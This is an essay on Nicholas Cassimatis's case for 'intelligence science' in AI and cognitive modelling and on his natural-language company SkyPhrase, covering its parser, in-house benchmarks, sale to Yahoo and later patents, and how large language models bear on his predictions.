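More prominent researchers were making similar appeals. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, an article based on his AAAI presidential address, Brachman (2006) urged researchers to reunite the separate branches of AI and return to the field's original mission. Langley organised another symposium in 2011. Its stated objective, according to EIS's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011), was to explain intelligence in computational terms and reproduce the whole range of human abilities.

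The field had given up the goal of human-level AI for understandable reasons. *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) recounts that early projects such as the General Problem Solver failed to reach it, and most researchers turned to narrower problems on which they could prove theorems or measure progress. Some welcomed the change because it made the field more rigorous. Wang and Goertzel, who had both contributed to the 2004 symposium, contrasted this with the view that the change had greatly held back conceptual and practical progress.

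### Birds, aeroplanes and model fit

In 2006 Cassimatis extended the complaint to the study of the mind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*, he argued that both fields must explain how a system made of unintelligent parts, such as neurons or transistors, can behave intelligently. He called this the intelligence problem. In his example, a hill symbol on a map means there is a hill there, unless the mapmaker lied, builders have since levelled the hill, or it was a sand dune that has moved. But if the dune is part of a historical site whose keepers preserve it, the symbol is reliable. Nobody could learn all of these exceptions in advance, but people recognise them almost instantly. They also find the few relevant facts among everything they know, often in less than a second.

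Cassimatis thought that cognitive scientists could do excellent work without getting any closer to answering such questions, though he did not think the field was on the wrong track. A linguist can use a theory to predict which sentences people will accept, even if the theory generates far more sentence structures than anyone could sort through in a second or two. A neuroscientist can find out where in the brain a process happens without learning how it works. AI researchers can likewise publish a faster planning program without showing that it has anything to do with human-level intelligence.

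He was most concerned with cognitive modelling, in which researchers write programs that reproduce human behaviour. Modellers usually judge a program by model fit, or how closely it reproduces measurements such as people's reaction times and error rates. Cassimatis compared them to imaginary scientists who model birds. These scientists could accurately predict mating patterns, or how the rate of wing-flapping varies with a bird's speed and weight, without learning how birds stay in the air.

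The Wright brothers' first aeroplane would have done badly by the standards of this imaginary science, because it predicted nothing about birds and its wings did not flap. If the brothers had tried to meet them, they might have spent decades studying what causes flapping before returning to aerodynamics. But their aeroplane flew, which showed that its principles were sufficient for flight. Cassimatis thought that without such a demonstration, nobody could be confident that the same principles fully explained how birds fly.

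He then applied the argument to two models he considered among the best in the field. Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth had modelled some of the mechanisms people use to understand sentences. Cassimatis thought a dozen more models as good as theirs would still not explain how a listener works out what a speaker has left unsaid. John Anderson had linked parts of his ACT-R architecture to brain activity measured while people solved algebra problems. According to Cassimatis, Anderson had said in a talk at RPI that such models apply only where the steps are set in advance, not where people have to find a solution themselves.

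Building aeroplanes helps to explain how birds fly because both depend on lift. Nobody knows whether brains and intelligent programs share a principle of similar importance, which weakens the analogy. Chess is the standard counterexample, because the programs that beat the best players did so largely by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Cassimatis replied that those programs could play only chess, and that designing a program to learn new games and carry its skills from one to another would have required new ideas as well as brute force. His case therefore depends on shortcuts being less likely to work as the tasks become more varied.

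### Intelligence science

His remedy was a new branch of cognitive science, "intelligence science", with its own standards and funding. He was partly concerned about careers. Proving a theorem or fitting reaction times will always be easier for researchers who don't also have to explain intelligence, so those who attempt both will be at a disadvantage wherever others set the standards. He wanted a field in which nobody could propose a general theory of the mind without addressing problems such as exceptions and relevance.

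Such a field would need ways to recognise partial success, and Cassimatis proposed four tests for a good challenge problem. It should be difficult enough that solving it takes a real advance, but easy in the sense that it requires little extra knowledge. Scenes of moving objects meet both conditions, whereas a program that reasons about Middle Eastern politics would have to know a great deal before it could show any intelligence. The problem should also allow incremental progress, so that researchers can demonstrate an improvement before solving all of it. Finally, it should be general, so that solving it helps with other problems. Cassimatis cited his parser as an example, because he had turned parsing into a problem in physical reasoning.

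He described how he had followed these rules with his own physical model. He kept looking for new classes of scenario that required different kinds of reasoning, some from developmental psychology and some he invented, and updated the model until it could handle each class. This is a sensible way to develop a program, but it tests the program poorly. After each update, the model should be tested on scenes its author has not seen, preferably from someone else. Otherwise it may be just a collection of special solutions, one for each class.

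The 2008 paper that Cassimatis wrote with Bello and Langley offers some protection against this. They proposed judging a model of higher-order thought by its ability to reason, solve problems, converse and learn as well as people do, the breadth of situations in which it can do so, and its parsimony, or how few mechanisms it needs. A program that gained a new mechanism for every scenario would score well on breadth but badly on parsimony. Cassimatis, Bello and Langley accepted that fitting quantitative data was valuable for other reasons, but argued that it did not measure any of these qualities. The activities they recommended instead included AI research itself and the search for parallels between domains, of which the parser was an example.

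Parsimony is hard to measure, however, because it depends on what counts as a mechanism. Polyscheme has only a handful of mechanisms if they are its common functions, but programmers can add as many specialists as they want.

The modellers' best answer is that behaving intelligently is not the same as thinking like a person. Without detailed data, nobody can tell whether a program works as the mind does. When the robot had to choose between two cones, for example, Polyscheme and ACT-R/S both found the right one, but by different means. If researchers do not have to account for details, they can also explain away each failure with an extra assumption, until no result could count against the model.

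Cassimatis accepted much of this, agreeing that nobody could claim to understand human intelligence without some way of knowing that a model's mechanisms, or at least its behaviour, matched what happens in people. But he argued that a model first had to explain the fact that people are intelligent at all. Many different programs can solve algebraic equations, so reaction times and errors are a good way to find out which of them resembles the mind. No program had human-level intelligence, so there were no candidates to compare in this way.

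He imagined researchers who had built a program that could discuss a person's schedule as well as a human assistant, including asking questions when it was unsure. He thought it would be absurd to tell them they had learned nothing about the mind because the program's reaction times were slightly wrong. They might have to spend years running experiments on each of its dozens of components, without knowing whether those were the ones that mattered.

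He kept the argument in the revised version that Wang and Goertzel published in 2012. He added that the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation, was the wrong standard, because the aeroplane had been an advance even though it convinced no one that it was a bird.

Researchers can also try to combine breadth with detailed evidence. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) recommends that experimenters use a wider range of tasks, closer to the variety of situations their theories are supposed to cover. A model would then have to perform capably in many settings and be tested against human data in each.

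Cassimatis's reply is persuasive for abilities that no program has, such as the open-ended conversation of his imaginary assistant. It is a much weaker defense of his own models of perspective-taking and false belief. Several programs could already do those tasks, so by his own reasoning reaction times and error rates were the right evidence.

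## SkyPhrase, Yahoo and later work in industry

In 2013, Cassimatis was running a company that answered questions about football. He had used one such question in 2006, about the first Pittsburgh Steelers game after Thanksgiving, as an example of the profusion problem. A schedule gives the date of every game, but a program also has to know that Thanksgiving falls on the fourth Thursday of November. Fans could also ask about the first game after Labor Day, the trade deadline or last week's snowstorm, and no programmer can list in advance everything they might mention.

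Cassimatis and two of his graduate students founded SkyPhrase in 2011 to make natural-language interfaces, which turn ordinary sentences into queries or commands a computer can carry out. The technology grew out of research at RPI. *Human-Level Natural Language Understanding* (Bignoli, 2013), a doctoral dissertation that Cassimatis supervised, describes the company's parser as a specialised program inspired by the laboratory's work on Polyscheme, particularly on reasoning about time and identity. The parser handled language much more efficiently than a general-purpose Polyscheme system could. The company kept the parser's details secret.

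In 2012 SkyPhrase had some seed funding, accepted donations through PayPal and sold an iPhone app for 99 cents. In 2013 it won one of that year's first awards from Breakout Labs, a Thiel Foundation project that supports young science companies. The Thiel Foundation's *Breakout Labs Funds Two Companies Creating Radically Distinct Interfaces* (2013) describes SkyPhrase as a way to combine logical and statistical methods, which had competed in language research. VentureBeat reported $350,000 for SkyPhrase and a second company, Stealth Biosciences, but did not make clear whether they shared it or each received that amount. Han Huang also invested in SkyPhrase.

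### The dictionary and the library

By November 2012, according to 33rd Square's *SkyPhrase Aims To Understand You Better Than Siri* (2012), the software could search Gmail, Twitter and the travel site Orbitz. A user could ask for "emails that Jane sent me during the holidays containing pictures". This is a small version of the Thanksgiving problem, because emails have dates but aren't labeled as holiday messages. The Gmail search used only subject lines, senders, times and attachment types, not the text of the emails.

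Cassimatis thought that Apple, Google and other large companies were taking the wrong approach to language. In MacSurfer's *Artificial-Intelligence Professor Makes a Search App to Outsmart Siri*, he said, "We memorize the dictionary to read the Library of Congress," whereas Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was trying to memorise the library itself. He meant that SkyPhrase learned words and the rules for combining them, while its rivals stored whole requests.

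Suppose a football service covers 100 players, 20 statistics and 10 conditions, such as playing on artificial turf. With 130 dictionary entries and a few rules, it can interpret 20,000 questions. A program that stored every question separately would need 20,000 patterns, and one new statistic would add another thousand. This exaggerates the difference, because a stored pattern can have a blank for the player's name. But blanks help less when users combine several conditions in ways the programmer did not expect.

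In October 2013 SkyPhrase launched two free services, one for fantasy football and one for Google Analytics, which records visits to websites. In fantasy football, people pick imaginary teams of real players and score points based on how those players perform, so they have reason to look up statistics. The company's example queries included "How many yards does Adrian Peterson average on turf?" and a request for an alert whenever someone scored in the Steelers game. Users could also send questions through Twitter.

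### From a sentence to a query

For each subject, SkyPhrase's parser needed a model with three parts:

- An ontology, which arranges the things people talk about into categories. A telescope is a tool, for example, and a tool is an object.
- A lexicon, which links words to those categories. "See", "saw" and "seeing" all lead to the same kind of event.
- A set of constructions, which are patterns that combine categories and specify what the combination means.

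Bignoli works through the query "Chinese restaurants in Troy, NY". The lexicon links "restaurants" to the category Restaurant, and the parser records that the word is plural. A construction then connects the restaurants to "Troy, NY" through a relation called Location. The parser marks the restaurants as the semantic head, which the rest of the query describes. It outputs all of this as a short structured file, which a separate program turns into an action. Here, that program could send the user to the right page of a restaurant website. "Chinese" stays in the text "chinese restaurants" and does not become a separate fact about the food, so the website still has to interpret it.

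Football and web traffic required more exact queries. A forum user who described SkyPhrase as "my company", rich_c (2013), in *Natural language commands for Google Analytics*, gave the example "which keywords generated the most traffic to the register page in the last week". The service translated such questions into API calls, the requests that one program sends to another. Any request that answers this question has to contain the following parts:

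| Words in the question | What the request has to specify |
|---|---|
| which keywords | List the search terms that brought people to the site |
| generated the most traffic | Count the visits for each term and sort them from highest to lowest |
| to the register page | Leave out visits to other pages |
| in the last week | Give a start date and an end date |

With a football database, SkyPhrase could probably have answered the Steelers question in much the same way. A developer would add Thanksgiving to the lexicon, write a construction for a game after a date, and have the program calculate the holiday's date and pick the first game after it. A developer would have to do the same for the trade deadline, and the program still could not handle the snowstorm. By covering only football statistics, the company kept the list of additions short enough to be practical, but it had no general solution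 to the profusion problem.

The models also took skilled work to build. For "I saw the man with a telescope", Bignoli needed a separate set of constructions for each of the two readings. The parser then used statistics to choose the more likely one.

Bignoli also describes how a Polyscheme parser would make this choice, which Cassimatis had not shown in 2006. Each rule has a penalty for breaking it, and the program represents each reading as a possible world. If the program's data include the fact that the speaker has no telescope, the world in which the speaker looks through one gets a higher penalty. The program selects the world with the lowest penalty that leaves nothing unresolved. Knowledge about telescopes can therefore affect the grammar, as Cassimatis had wanted.

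### Company tests and outside trials

SkyPhrase made strong claims about its technology. In a company profile quoted by Backaitis, in *Smarter Than Siri*, it said that within its chosen areas it could understand more complex language, and more precisely, than any other technology. Bignoli tested the parser against commercial rivals in the summer of 2013, with these results:

| Type of query | Number | SkyPhrase | Siri | Google | Wolfram Alpha |
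|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 256 | 96.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 24.6% |
| Sports statistics, up to 7 words | 677 | 95.4% | not tested | not tested | 36.6% |
| Sports statistics, 8 to 14 words | 273 | 83.5% | not tested | not tested | 13.2% |

Wolfram Alpha, a service that calculates answers from its own databases, timed out on 39 of the restaurant queries. Even if it had answered all 39 correctly, it would have scored only 39.8 percent. The sports results fit Cassimatis's argument about the dictionary. Longer questions combine more parts, and SkyPhrase's accuracy fell by about an eighth on them, while Wolfram Alpha's fell by almost two thirds.

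However, these were in-house tests. Cassimatis had founded the company and supervised the dissertation, and Bignoli had written SkyPhrase's tutorial. SkyPhrase also had a model for each of the two subjects, whereas its rivals had to handle questions on any subject. In describing the experiments, Bignoli does not say whether the developers had seen the test questions when they built the models. If they had, the scores would reveal little about how the parser handled new questions.

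Outside trials were much smaller. The reporter whose article appeared on MacSurfer tried SkyPhrase's own example queries on Siri, which failed on them. The reporter thought that SkyPhrase looked more like a demonstration than a finished service, and that it was hard for users to know what they could ask. In Fantasy Sandbox's *Profile* (2013), a blogger asked the football service which players had gained the most yards against the Dallas Cowboys that season, and it correctly added running and receiving yards. The blogger was impressed by this and other answers, but found the service slow and disliked having to choose between several search boxes. It had no statistics for linemen or defensive backs. These trials suggest that the product worked, but they are too small to give an accuracy rate.

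### The sale to Yahoo

On 2 December 2013, about two months after the launch of the football and analytics services, Yahoo announced that it had bought SkyPhrase. Neither company disclosed the price. The four-person team moved to Yahoo Labs in New York, where, a Yahoo spokesperson told Vator, they would be "focused on building Yahoo experiences". Yahoo already had a large fantasy sports business and had bought a maker of fantasy sports apps that July, so the football service was an obvious fit. But companies often buy a start-up mainly to hire its engineers, and without a price or a stated plan, the sale is weak evidence of how much Yahoo valued the technology.

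Shortly before the sale, SkyPhrase was promoting its tools to outside developers. In a post quoted in TechRadar's *Yahoo reaches for SkyPhrase in a natural language processing purchase*, the company said that people with little knowledge of linguistics or AI could easily use the tools to build interfaces to their own data. Bignoli was more cautious, writing that people still had to build every model by hand and that automating this work was perhaps the most pressing task. He expected categories to be fairly easy for a program to learn and words to be harder, while constructions would probably need large collections of specially annotated text. Cassimatis had likewise left automation for the last stage of his substrate programme.

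### Patents and later posts

Patents are the best record of what happened to the technology. Patent Leaderboard's *Nicholas L. Cassimatis* lists seven, granted between 2014 and 2021 to Yahoo and the companies that took over its business, Oath and Verizon. Two cover a classifier that identifies the subject of an input, which a service needs when it has a separate model for each subject.

Three more cover a parser for untidily written messages. *Hybrid Grammatical and Ungrammatical Parsing* (Govindarajulu, Cassimatis and Scally, 2018), whose application Yahoo filed in August 2016, compares two ways of using the same hand-written model. A strict parser follows the grammar and can interpret "rooms in paris next month and dorms in Boston after Christmas", but fails if the words are out of order. A loose parser only looks for words of the right type to fill each blank, such as a place or a date.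 It can handle "rooms in paris omg so excited!!!" but can't match the dates to the cities in the longer request.

Their solution is to run the strict parser first and measure how complete its result is. If it falls below a threshold, the program fills the remaining blanks by type. Suppose the strict parser finds a request for dorms but no location. Paris and Boston are both places, so the program can choose the one the first parse used less often, or the one closer to where a location would normally appear.

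The central model in this design closely resembles SkyPhrase's, since it also maps words and phrases to typed objects. Govindarajulu and his co-inventors still gave the original commercial argument for it, that machine-learning systems needed a large team and many past queries for each new subject, while a written model did not. However, the strict parser finishes before the loose one begins, so the two can't correct each other partway through, as Polyscheme was mainly meant to allow. The simpler arrangement may have been good enough for short travel requests.

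Cassimatis was still at RPI in November 2013, when Bignoli submitted the dissertation. The 2016 application lists him in Sunnyvale, California, where Yahoo had its headquarters. It is unclear when he left RPI or Yahoo, or where he worked afterwards. The later patents are not enough to establish this, because patent offices often take years to grant a patent.

### Language models and the profusion problem

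In 2006 Cassimatis wrote that existing learning methods could not solve the profusion problem by themselves. In 2013 Bignoli made the stronger prediction that more data and computing power were unlikely to fix the weaknesses of statistical language systems. He advised readers to be particularly wary of algorithms that relied on faster computers.

Large language models have since proved him wrong. These are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, mainly to predict what comes next. In 2026 someone can describe a football database to a general-purpose model, ask about the first Steelers game after Thanksgiving, and get a working query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The same model can write queries about restaurants or web traffic without anyone building a lexicon for each subject. It can supply the date of Thanksgiving itself and, if it has access to a search engine,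 look up the date of the snowstorm.

This counts against much of Cassimatis's argument. His main objection to learning methods was that they worked within a single formalism, but this limited them much less than he expected. Networks acquired both broad knowledge and many procedures from text, without specialists or common functions. They learned the dictionary by reading the library, in terms of his remark about Siri. In his defense, he was writing about the methods of 2006, and the transformer, the network design behind current language models, did not appear until 2017. But his reason for doubting those methods applied to neural networks in general.

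Language models can also be read as supporting his substrate hypothesis, which predicted easy transfer between domains. One model can now discuss football, tax law and cooking. Developers also often connect these models to search engines, databases and programs that run code. To answer the Steelers question, a model might look up the holiday, calculate the date in code and then check the fixture list. If the search turns up something unexpected, the model can change its plan before the next step, much as input from Polyscheme's camera could change the course of a search.

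The resemblance is only partial. Cassimatis expected researchers to build the substrate themselves, but language models acquired their abilities through training, and it is not clear that they rely on a similarly small set of mechanisms. Tools such as databases also have a more limited role than Polyscheme's specialists, because they contribute only when the model queries them, while every specialist contributed at every step.
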